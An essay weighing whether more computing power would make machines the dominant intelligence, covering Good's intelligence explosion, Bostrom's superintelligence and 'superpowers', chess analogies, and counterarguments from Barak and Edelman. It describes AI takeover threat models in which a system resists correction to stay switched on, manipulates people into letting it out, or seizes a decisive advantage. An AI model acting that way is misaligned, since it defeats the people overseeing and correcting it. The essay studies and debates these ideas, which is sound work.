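# Whether greater computing power would make machines the dominant intelligence, and the limits of superintelligence

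## The claim and the terms it uses

The claim that greater computing power would make machines the dominant intelligence concerns the long-run development of artificial intelligence (AI). It holds that a machine that can do far more computation than a human brain would come to think better than people about nearly everything, and would therefore end up in control of them. The mathematician Irving John Good set out the essentials of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book on the subject, *Superintelligence* (2014).

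### Two steps

The claim combines two arguments. The first is that a machine with enough computing power will become good at nearly everything that takes thought. The second is that anything much better than people at nearly everything that takes thought will control what happens to them.

Good came close to stating the step from power to skill. He thought it "fairly probable" that, if anyone could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, doubling the cost would yield one far beyond any human. He later priced a simulated brain at ten dollars per artificial neuron, so for him more money roughly meant more hardware. The usual evidence for the step from skill to control is our own species. Bostrom (2009), in a short essay also titled *Superintelligence*, wrote that humanity owes its "dominant position on Earth" to the ingenuity of its brains, not to its muscles or teeth.

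It is quite possible to accept either step and reject the other. Suppose you think a superintelligent machine would certainly take control. You may still doubt that computing power is what makes a machine superintelligent, because somebody also has to find the right program. An early paper, Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), has the point in one line: "Superintelligence requires software as well as hardware." To imitate the brain, on Bostrom's account, engineers would need suitable learning rules, a workable initial architecture and a rich supply of sensory input on top of the raw speed. He expected them to get all of these, and to get superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century. But someone less hopeful about the software could keep the rest of his view and conclude that very fast computers will remain very fast calculators. (Rejecting this step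 doesn't refute the conclusion, either. A clever enough program might get to superintelligence on modest hardware.)

Other people accept that machines could become more capable than humans but deny that they would take control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several examples. Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people around because it would depend on them for energy and chips. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues think such arguments underestimate what a superintelligence could do, and part of their case rests on the definition of "superintelligence".

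### What the words mean

*Computing power* is the number of elementary operations a machine can perform, either per second or over a whole training run (the period in which an AI system learns from data). Multiplying the rate by the running time gives the total, so a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second for a million seconds (about twelve days) performs 10^21 operations.

Comparing a machine with a brain on this scale is harder, because nobody knows how to count a brain's operations. Bostrom's 1998 paper gives two estimates. The first multiplies 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, which comes to over 10^17 operations per second. The second, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, starts with the computing needed to do the retina's job, which programmers roughly know how to do, and scales it up to the whole brain, giving 10^14. The estimates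 differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so "more computing power than a human" is an imprecise threshold, even leaving aside what that power could achieve.

A *narrow system* performs well at one task or a small family of tasks. Chess programs are the standard example. A special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor was enough to play like a grandmaster, although Bostrom recounts that people had expected this to require a good deal of general intelligence, including abstract concepts, flexible plans, and perhaps a model of the opponent's thinking. He writes of the resulting machine, "It plays chess; it can do no other." A *general system* can take on many kinds of problems, including kinds its builders didn't plan for. Generality comes in degrees. When Bostrom wrote, almost every AI system in use was narrow. Today's language models, which learn from large amounts of text and usually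 from further trial and reward, attempt many kinds of tasks but do some much better than others.

Any useful definition of superintelligence has to include this breadth. Without it, as AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* points out, a pocket calculator would qualify, since it beats every human at arithmetic. Good used the term "ultraintelligent machine" for a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine could also design better machines, and he based his idea of an "intelligence explosion" on this. Bostrom's book, as quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, defines *superintelligence* as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain that matters to us. He leaves open whether it does so through speed, numbers or better thinking.

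Good's standard is stricter than Bostrom's because it requires a machine to surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. A machine that outthought everybody at physics, law and strategy but wrote poor limericks would fail Good's test. It would pass Bostrom's as long as limericks don't count as a domain of interest, so applying his looser definition requires deciding which domains do count. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) notes that Bostrom concedes that a similar definition of his is vague.

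Bostrom's 1998 version of the definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They do things no individual can, but they aren't single intellects, and they are worse than one human brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. The definition also lists social skills among the things a superintelligence must be much better at than humans. A machine that is brilliant at mathematics but hopeless with people therefore isn't superintelligent, and a critic who imagines one is disputing the step from computing power to broad skill. The definition doesn't settle how much a machine could achieve with better social skills, because it compares the machine with human persuaders and doesn't specify how hard the audience is to persuade.

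*Dominance* means lasting control over what happens, including over rivals who resist. Winning at a task does not by itself give the winner that control. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but gained no control over him or anything else outside the game. Bostrom uses the comparison of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on what humans do than on what gorillas do. Humans would still be dominant in this sense if they had never beaten a gorilla at any particular task.

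### Superior, optimal and omnipotent

Much confusion comes from using *superior*, *optimal* and *omnipotent* interchangeably. A player is superior if it is better than a particular rival, optimal if it does as well as the situation allows, and omnipotent if it can bring about any outcome.

A player can be optimal without being omnipotent, as noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) shows. There are nine squares for the opening mark, eight for the reply and so on, which makes at most 362,880 ways for a game to go. A small computer can check them all and show that each side can always get at least a draw. A program that has done this plays optimally and exploits mistakes, but it always draws against an opponent who makes none. A computer a billion times faster would also draw, because there is no better move to find. Jonathan Schaeffer and his team solved draughts (checkers), a much larger game, with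 the help of a database of 39 trillion endgame positions, and found that perfect play by both sides also leads to a draw.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) makes the same point with noughts and crosses in *Superintelligent*, but adds that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game might sabotage its human opponent. The proof that nobody can force a win covers only marks on a grid. So a limit that holds inside a game carries over to the world only if the machine has to stay inside the game, and people disagree about whether it would have to.

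Chess shows a different kind of limit, because a position may already be lost. An engine (a program that plays a board game) can find the best available move and still lose. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal tested this on Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human. Titotal, a casual player by their own account, removed Stockfish's queen before the start and won nine games out of ten. Giving the engine more time and a deeper search didn't save it.

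"Lost" here means lost against good enough play, and people often don't play well enough. People who started a rook ahead of another engine, Leela, had to play almost flawlessly to win. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), no human won a game with an accuracy score below 97%. An engine in a lost position can still win if its human opponent makes a mistake, but it has that chance only because it is the stronger player.

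The claim that machines would become dominant does not require them to be omnipotent, and Yudkowsky explicitly denies that a superintelligence would be. He claims that no human should be able to spot a plan that would serve the machine's goals better than the one it is following. He also warns against taking comfort from the mere existence of limits, since a supernova's heat is also finite and a flame-retardant suit would not protect anyone from it.

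No machine could behave optimally at every task, at least if that means making perfect use of all available information. Bostrom gives the example of a screen with a million pixels, each either on or off. It has 2^1,000,000 possible states, which is more than the number of computations anyone expects to take place in the observable universe, so no machine could list them all, let alone reason about each one. The claim about dominance therefore has to rest on superiority, which is a matter of degree.

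### Measuring superiority

For two-player games there is a standard way to put a number on the degree. The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised it for the United States Chess Federation, and chess organisations around the world now use versions of it. Each player has a rating, which goes up after better results than expected and down after worse ones. The difference between two ratings gives the *expected score*, the average a player should get per game if a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0:

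expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((rival's rating − own rating) / 400))

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is 0 and the expected score is 1 / (1 + 1), or one half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten, so a lead of 800 points makes it 100 to 1. The exponent is then −800/400 = −2, and the stronger player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 99% of the points.

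Now take titotal, who estimates their own rating at about 1100, against Stockfish 14, with an estimated rating of 3549. The gap is 2,449 points. Divide by 400 and the exponent is about 6.12; 10 to that power is about 1.33 million; and the expected score is roughly one in 1.3 million. (For comparison, Magnus Carlsen, whom titotal lists at 2853, would expect a little under 2% against the same engine.)

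I wouldn't lean on that one in 1.3 million.

titotal's own comment on the figure is, in effect, that such estimates are crude when the gap is very large, and that the real chance of a win is probably even lower, about the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program. An expected score also includes draws, so it isn't the chance of winning. Ratings are strictly comparable only among players in the same pool, and amateurs and top engines hardly ever share one.

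An Elo rating also leaves out two things that matter for the larger claim. It doesn't measure how close a player is to optimal play. Perfect players of noughts and crosses would all have the same rating, and more computing power would not help one beat another. The formula also doesn't account for one side starting with an advantage. From a level start, titotal should score one point in 1.3 million games against Stockfish, but titotal won nine games in ten with an extra queen.

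Views on the claim fall roughly into three camps. Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that machines can become far better than people at nearly everything that takes thought, and that people could easily lose control to them. Titotal and others accept that machines may become far more intelligent than people, but hold that intelligence gives only limited power against an opponent with enough resources. The machine-learning researcher François Chollet, whom AI Myths quotes at length, holds that intelligence is always specialised to particular problems and surroundings, so there is no single quantity for more computing power to increase.

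## The case that greater computing power leads to machine dominance

### How much hardware is enough

The argument from hardware needs a figure for how fast a computer must be to do what a brain does. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, took his from the eye. The retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eyeball, picks out edges and movement before it passes anything on to the brain, and roboticists had written programs that do much the same job. A retina handles about ten images a second, each of about a million points, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions to check one point. That gives

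10 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second, the usual unit at the time). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS, which is 10^14 instructions per second.

This assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does about as much useful work as a cubic centimetre of retina, which nobody knows. It also assumes very efficient programs. The figure leaves only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec admits is probably too few to simulate one. He had in mind programs that get the same results as whole clumps of neurons with less computation than simulating each neuron would take.

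Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program spends about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue had the equivalent of roughly 3 million MIPS while playing, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov were nearly equal in strength, the estimate fits if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec found that fraction plausible, but a tenth or a hundredth is plausible too, so the check rules out only very large errors.

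Moravec also made a bolder claim, that AI improves at about the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. In robot vision, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line on a mottled background, 10 MIPS to follow a patch of varied greys, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Programs for reading print improved similarly. The good ones of the late 1980s ran at about 10 MIPS and relied on hand-built rules for the parts of letters, while their successors at 100 MIPS could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

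Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI made disappointingly little progress, which is an obvious problem for this argument. Moravec answers that AI researchers never got that power. Their funding shrank, more groups had to share it, and they bought cheaper machines, so a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS throughout those thirty years. Chess was the main exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity, and a machine did reach the top level of play. This explanation fits the facts, but chess also has exact rules and a definite result, which make it easier to program than conversation. We can't tell from Moravec's history whether the computing power or the easier problem mattered more.

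Moravec expected cheap machines capable of 100 million MIPS in the 2020s, with "brains" costing about $1,000. The date follows from the rate at which computing power doubles. By 1998 an individual AI program could use about 500 MIPS, so reaching 100 million would take a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings. At one doubling a year, the hardware would arrive around 2016, and at one every eighteen months, around 2024. He was about right on raw speed. The best graphics cards for home computers now do around 10^14 simple arithmetic operations a second, although they cost more than $1,000 and an arithmetic operation isn't quite equivalent to one of his instructions. He expected the skills themselves to take much longer. He compared them to a landscape slowly being flooded, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and social interaction among the peaks, which he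 thought would stay dry for up to another half century.

### Where the software comes from

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a broader version of the argument in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). The philosopher John Searle, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books, quotes him as counting about thirty-two doublings of computer speed and capacity since the 1940s, a roughly four-billion-fold increase. Kurzweil expected silicon chips to reach their limits around 2020 and another technology to replace them without a pause in progress. He thought intelligence consisted of finding the right formulas and applying them repeatedly, so a machine with enough computing power could solve any solvable problem. He conceded that somebody would have to find the formulas first, but thought this would take only a few more decades.

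Kurzweil didn't expect machines to dominate anyone, though. He thought people would move their own minds onto better hardware, and that people and robots would then have no real difference to fight over.

Moravec's and Kurzweil's arguments both depend on people finding the right formulas, which a skeptic may doubt they will. The best reply is in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning by trial and reward, argues that computation can find most of the formulas, so people don't have to. By his account, AI researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into their programs over seventy years. This helped for a while, but then the benefit stopped, and a simpler method that used far more computation overtook these programs.

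Sutton concludes from the history of AI research that two general methods, search and learning, seem to keep improving however much computation researchers give them. In chess, programs that relied on deep search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, statistical methods that did a lot of computation beat methods built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that learn from examples replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

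If he is right, greater computing power can itself produce part of the software needed, and the inference from computing power to broad skill is much stronger than in Moravec's or Kurzweil's version. But people still had to invent the search and learning methods. All four of his examples also have plenty of practice material and a clear way to mark answers right or wrong, unlike a task such as running a country. And "keep improving" doesn't specify how much skill a given amount of extra computation adds, which has to be measured.

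The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) took a more cautious view of much the same history. In *The Singularity*, he called software the biggest bottleneck and thought hardware trends were a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one half. He was writing before most of the successes of large neural networks, which have since supported Sutton's view.

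### Searle's objection

Searle had a different complaint about Kurzweil. He argued that even if computers did everything Kurzweil said they would, none of it would be thinking.

Searle asks us to imagine a man who doesn't know chess, locked in a room with a rule book. People outside pass him slips of paper with symbols that stand for chess positions, and he looks up which symbols to pass back as moves. If the rule book is good enough, he wins, and the people outside conclude that he understands chess, though he has no idea he is playing it. Searle says Deep Blue is in the same position as the man, and a faster computer would only shuffle symbols faster. He argues that simulating a brain doesn't give a computer a mind, just as simulating a stomach doesn't let it digest a pizza.

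This is a serious objection to Kurzweil, who wanted people to move into computers and presumably wanted them to remain conscious there. It weakens the claim about dominance much less, because that claim requires only that machines produce better results. Kasparov lost the match whether or not anything inside Deep Blue understood chess, and Searle himself allows that we may call the machine more intelligent in a loose sense, "because it can produce better results". Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour and argues that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

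Someone might defend the objection by arguing that a machine without understanding will sooner or later do something stupid. They may be right, but then the lack of understanding will show up in the results as bad play. Kasparov lost the opening game of his 1996 match against Deep Blue, then found the machine's weaknesses, won three of the remaining games and drew the other two. An improved Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch, though by Searle's standard it had no more understanding than the old one.

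Searle also says that Kasparov's real opponent was a team of engineers and programmers. This is a better argument against machine dominance than the Chess Room. A machine that plays brilliant chess for its owners adds to their power but has none of its own. The case for machine dominance therefore has to explain how a machine could gain power independent of the people who built it.

### The intelligence explosion

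Good's "intelligence explosion" is the best-known explanation. The argument has four steps:

1. People build a machine that is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is better at that too.
3. It can therefore design a better machine than any that people could design. People designed the first machine, so the new one can be better than the first.
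4. The new machine is a better designer again, and the process repeats until human intelligence is "left far behind".

Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else after the first such machine, as long as it was obedient enough to teach them how to control it. He was more hopeful than many who now cite him, and opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early. He also considered a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could gradually improve itself instead.

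The argument depends mostly on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as at the start. Chalmers also gives an example of diminishing returns, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The product 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … never gets above about 1.21, so the machines could go on improving each other forever without becoming more than about 21% more intelligent than at the start.

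So self-improvement alone doesn't imply an explosion, and everything depends on the rate of return. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also treats the matter as one of returns on reinvested thinking, and calls it an open problem. In the argument's favour, the thesis doesn't have to hold forever. If a hundredfold gain is enough for superintelligence, 49 good generations will do, and it makes no difference if returns collapse at the fiftieth. (All this takes for granted that "100 times as intelligent" means something. Chalmers points out that on a suitably rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one, the same machines might show no explosion.)

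There is also a version in which the machines only get faster. In 1996 Yudkowsky supposed that computer speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years. Designers who think twice as fast then need only one year for the next, and the one after takes six months:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

On paper, the speed becomes infinite after four years. Physical limits would stop it before then, and chip factories probably would too, since they take time to build however fast the designers think. Chalmers accepts the physical limits but doubts that human brains are anywhere near them. Yudkowsky originally forecast a singularity (which Chalmers uses to mean an intelligence explosion) by 2021, but he disowned both the date and the argument from hardware trends long before that year.

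Chalmers then restates Good's argument without assuming a general quantity called intelligence. He starts with an ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming. If better programmers can write programs that are even better at programming, then programming ability grows rapidly. Any other ability that rises with it also grows rapidly, and his examples include doing science, making weapons and taking over the world. He says it is a substantive question whether the ability to take over the world does rise with programming ability, and critics can challenge the argument at that step.

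### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three ways a machine could be superintelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, part of Katja Grace's reading guide to his book, summarizes them.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a detailed copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, includes his estimates that such a copy could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon at ten thousand times human speed, and do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day at a million times. The second figure is about right if the copy never rests, since eight hours times a million is a little over 900 years. The outside world would seem very slow to a mind running at that speed, because waiting one second for somebody to answer a question would feel like waiting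 more than eleven days.

A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together. Adding members or organising them better makes it stronger, and it does best on problems that split into parts that members can work on at the same time. Companies are the nearest thing that exists today, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*, but Bostrom reserves the term for something far more capable than any present human group.

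Software can combine the two, because a program that has learned a skill can be copied and run in many places at once. Moravec noted in 1998 that developers spent months or years training a speech program, and then every customer's copy came already trained. Suppose a company has a program that works as well as a capable human professional, and runs a million copies of it at ten times human speed for a month. Suppose also that a human works 2,000 hours a year.

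- A 30-day month has 720 hours, and the copies don't sleep.
- At ten times human speed, each copy does 7,200 hours of work, or 3.6 working years.
- A million copies do 3.6 million working years.

A firm with 100,000 employees would need 36 years to work the same number of hours. If the copies worked only office hours, the total would fall to about 830,000 working years. Running the whole workforce would require 10^21 instructions per second by Moravec's figure for one brain, or 10^24 operations per second by Bostrom's higher estimate of 10^17 per brain.

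The total can mislead, however. No single copy has had more than 3.6 years to think, so a problem that needs twenty years of consecutive thought and can't be divided among the copies is still unsolved at the end of the month. Adding copies also doesn't correct a blind spot they all share, or shorten an experiment that takes a month to run. The example makes a strong case for software, mathematics and planning, and a weaker one for work that involves growing cells or persuading a parliament.

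Bostrom's third form, *quality superintelligence*, is a mind that can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster at the work they can do. Chalmers also defines superintelligence by quality, as a mind at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. A faster mouse, or a million mice, could not prove a theorem in geometry. Quality superintelligence is the form that would matter most and the hardest to reason about, since nobody can give an example of a thought that no human could have.

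### From skill to control

Since the first computers, people have expected machines' skill to give them control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) records that Alan Turing thought in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Bostrom tried to work out which skills would let a machine do this, and named six *cognitive superpowers*. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading guide, explains what some of them are for. Intelligence amplification would let a machine make itself more intelligent. Strategising would let it achieve distant goals and overcome opposition, and social manipulation would let it persuade people to help it or let it out. The other three, hacking, technology research and economic productivity, would bring it computers, weapons and money.

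A machine wouldn't need all six at first. On this view, a machine that was excellent at AI research but bad with people could build the social skills it lacked. Bostrom expects it to develop new abilities as it needs them, including "empathy, political acumen" and anything else people think computers lack. This is the strongest answer to the common picture of a superintelligence as a very good calculator that can't talk to people. But the argument assumes that a machine can acquire political acumen through research, without the years of practice with real people that politicians seem to need.

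Bostrom's conclusion also follows partly from his definitions. If "strategising" means achieving goals against opposition, then a machine with that superpower will beat its opponents more or less by definition. This doesn't establish whether great intelligence would give a machine that power in a world where its opponents already own nearly everything.

A machine also needs a reason to take control. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument. It is hard to specify what we want a machine to do, so we are likely to give a powerful system a goal slightly different from the one we meant. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if you stay switched on, have more resources, and stop people from changing your goal. The system therefore has a reason to resist when its makers try to correct the mistake, even if it has no malice or ambition. If it is also far better than they are at planning and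 persuasion, it can probably anticipate what they will try. The argument is weaker for a machine that only answers questions than for one that pursues long-range goals in the world, and it holds only if the machine becomes superintelligent before anyone corrects the goal.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of forecasters who think that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will get a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough military and economic superiority to dominate everyone else. They argue that once AI systems do most AI research, the leader will improve faster than its rivals, so even a small lead will become insurmountable. They think the same systems could also produce new weapons, disable an enemy's ability to strike back, or run huge swarms of drones.

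Exponential growth alone does not support the conclusion about small leads. Suppose two rivals both double their capability every four months and one is four months ahead. The leader is twice as capable as the follower today and will still be twice as capable in ten years. The absolute gap grows enormously, but the follower always reaches the leader's present level four months later. To lengthen its lead, the leader must grow at a faster rate or use its temporary advantage to stop the follower altogether. Some of the forecasters expect the leader to stop its rivals by threats or force.

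These forecasters also expect the builders to keep control of what they build, in which case a government or company would dominate by using the machine. Amadori and colleagues call another view the "extinction doctrine": people would lose control of superintelligent AI, and humanity would then die out or lose its power for good. The machine itself becomes dominant only in this second view.

### Losing to a better player

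Critics often ask how a machine would take over. Yudkowsky and Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, both answer with a chess analogy. You can predict that you will lose to a much stronger player without knowing which moves will beat you, because predicting those moves would require being that good yourself. For example, an amateur rated 1100 playing Magnus Carlsen, rated 2853, has an expected score of about one point in 24,000 games.

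Yudkowsky can't predict a better player's moves, but he can predict that the player will win, because he knows that is what the player is trying to do. He argues that if a machine is much better than people at steering the world, and its goals conflict with ours, we should likewise expect it to get its way. Our failure to think of its winning plan should not reassure us, because even if we blocked every attack we could imagine, a smarter machine might find others.

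The chess analogy is a good argument against demanding a detailed story, but it doesn't show that the machine is the better player. We know from thousands of results how strong Carlsen is, and both sides in chess start with the same pieces. There is no comparable record for taking over the world, and people would start with a large material advantage, which in chess can be enough to beat a far stronger opponent. Asking "how?" is also sometimes a way of checking whether a winning plan exists. In noughts and crosses, for example, even the best player can't force a win, so "it would think of something" doesn't answer the question.

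A careful believer can accept all this, because the claim requires only that machines have a large enough lead in enough of the areas that decide who is in control. The lead must outweigh what people start with, including the armies, the power stations and whatever AI systems are still on their side. Two or three areas might be enough. A machine that could break into most computers and persuade most officials might not need to invent any weapons, while one that led the world at chess, Go and protein chemistry might be nowhere near taking control. Showing that machines have limits therefore doesn't refute the claim unless those limits are low enough to prevent such a lead.

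### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky sometimes asks people to imagine an all-powerful machine, a thought experiment that is easily mistaken for a forecast. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky (2016) asks designers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would then do something terrible, he says, they have written a program that only ignorance and weakness hold in check, and they should write a different one.

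Yudkowsky argues that an AI that would do harm if it had unlimited power has a bug, even if it never gets that power. He compares it to a bug in a rocket. If NASA's engineers found that an alignment of four planets would make their software crash and the engines explode, they would fix the bug even if no such alignment was due for a century. A safety plan in which programmers watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button relies on the gains being slow enough for someone to reach the button. Yudkowsky would rather have the system detect the gain itself and stop until somebody has checked it.

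You can accept this standard and still think a machine takeover very unlikely, just as you can want a bridge to carry several times the heaviest traffic you expect. You can also expect a takeover and think the standard too strict for anyone to meet. Yudkowsky himself plans for machines with limits. He recommends backing up the safe design with a second line of defence, such as putting the computer in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case the design fails but the machine still has "realistic amounts of power".

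## The case that superior intelligence brings only limited power

### Two companies

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that a hostile AI would have to compete with people who by then would have powerful AI tools of their own. They hold this view even though they expect AI to overtake people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science, and assume for the sake of argument that somebody will build an AI system that can carry out plans lasting years.

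Some proponents of this view distinguish AI systems by their goals. A system with a *short-term goal* produces something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program, a bridge design or a won game of chess. A *long-term goal*, such as making a country richer over a generation or taking over the world, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence before trying it.

For machines to dominate, a company run and staffed entirely by AI would have to beat, by a wide margin, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. That requires both that powerful AIs with long-term goals exist and that, in several important fields, anyone relying on AIs with short-term goals falls far behind. Barak and Edelman doubt the second condition.

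One of their reasons is that engineers might be able to take apart a system built to pursue long-term goals and keep the useful pieces. Parts of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, inspired improvements to Stockfish, which is designed only to choose the next move. Another is that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. People took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates with brains no better than an ancient Greek's now learn it in a few terms. People might therefore be able to check a plan that they could never have thought of.

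### Looking further ahead

Barak and Edelman's main reason is that greater intelligence helps less with long-term planning. A large computer model of the atmosphere forecasts tomorrow's weather much better than a rule of thumb does. But because the atmosphere is chaotic, the model's forecast for a few weeks ahead is hardly better than the average for the time of year, and a more sophisticated model doesn't help much. They think economies and politics behave similarly, so a machine's advantage over people should be large for tasks that take days and small for strategies that take decades. They conclude that an AI engineer would be much more valuable than an AI chief executive.

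An AI chief executive would also be hard to trust. When a chess engine gives up its queen, the only full explanation may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. If a company strategy were like that, the board would have no summary to check, and the strategy would work only if everyone followed it to the end. An AI adviser that recommends selling at a loss this year to gain market share is easier to trust, because the directors can check whether market share has grown.

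On this view, most of the "superpowers" on Bostrom's list are less frightening than they sound. Hacking, technology research and economic productivity are the work of engineers and middle managers, who don't usually end up running countries. Barak and Edelman also doubt the power of social manipulation, pointing out that a large advantage in intelligence does little to help a person persuade a dog to give up a bone. But the dog's owner controls its food and whether it can go outside, so he has power over the dog without needing to persuade it.

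The step from poor long-range prediction to weak long-range power has a more serious problem. Good short-range decisions, made repeatedly, can add up to a large long-range advantage. If one company grows 1% a week faster than its rival, its size relative to the rival increases by 68% in a year and to about 177 times the starting ratio in ten years, without anyone having to see more than a week ahead. Barak and Edelman can reply that the human-led company has the same short-term AI, so neither company gets the extra 1%. This is a good reply if the tools are equally good and the people use them as fast as the rival does. The argument then depends more on who has which tools than on chaos.

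### The Swedish conscripts

Barak and Edelman support their view with data on Swedish men who took the army's entrance examination, which includes a test of cognitive ability. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó and his colleagues had matched the scores to the men's later occupations. The third column below gives the distance from the average man in standard deviations, the usual measure of how spread out scores are.

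| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
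| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The average head of a large company scored higher on cognitive tests than about 80% of men, and the average doctor higher than about 88%. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast and accurate thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. The average company head scored far below that level, even though companies pay enough to hire whomever they want.

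The data show that other things matter a lot in choosing leaders, but they don't show that a leader would gain little from being much more intelligent. Suppose that ten independent traits, including intelligence, matter equally for running a large company, and that chief executives are the top 1% on the total. The average chief executive would then be about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, which is almost exactly the Swedish figure, and would score 8.4 points across all ten. A machine that was average on nine traits but ten standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would score 10 points and be the better chief executive.

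This assumes that each extra point of intelligence is worth as much as the last, which Barak and Edelman deny. They may be right, but the conscripts can't settle the question. No human is ten standard deviations above the mean, so the data stop far short of the range that matters.

One pattern in the table also doesn't fit their account very well. Running a company of 250 people presumably involves more people and longer plans than running one of 15, so the test should matter less in the larger company. Yet chief executives' scores rise with company size. Doctors may do best simply because medical schools select for examination results and shareholders don't.

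### When people stopped helping chess engines

Chess players have tested for more than twenty years whether people with AI tools can compete with AI alone. In *freestyle* or *advanced* chess, players may consult any engine during the game. Enthusiasts call the combination of human and engine a *centaur*.

Arno Nickel (2014) reports in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that centaurs did better than engines alone in a series of tournaments between 2005 and 2008. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan checked the quality of their moves with a later engine, Stockfish 4. He compared about 850 tournament performances by freestyle players with about as many by engines alone from the same years. When he ranked the performances by how often a move matched Stockfish's first choice, freestyle players had 85 of the top 100, but their average error was slightly larger.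 You would expect this if the human operators usually improved on their engines but occasionally made bad mistakes.

By 2014 the human contribution was small. Nickel directed a tournament that year for thirty entrants, who each had ninety minutes per game plus fifteen seconds a move. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against engines running on their own, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. They scored 56% of the points, which corresponds to an advantage of about 40 Elo points. The gap between Magnus Carlsen and Stockfish is about 700 in titotal's figures. The centaurs also had the first move, as White, in 54 of the 96 games, and 20 of their 24 wins came in those games. With Black they scored only 44%. One privately built engine on very powerful hardware tied with the centaurs, with four wins each and 22 draws, so powerful enough hardware seems to have made up for the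 lack of a human partner.

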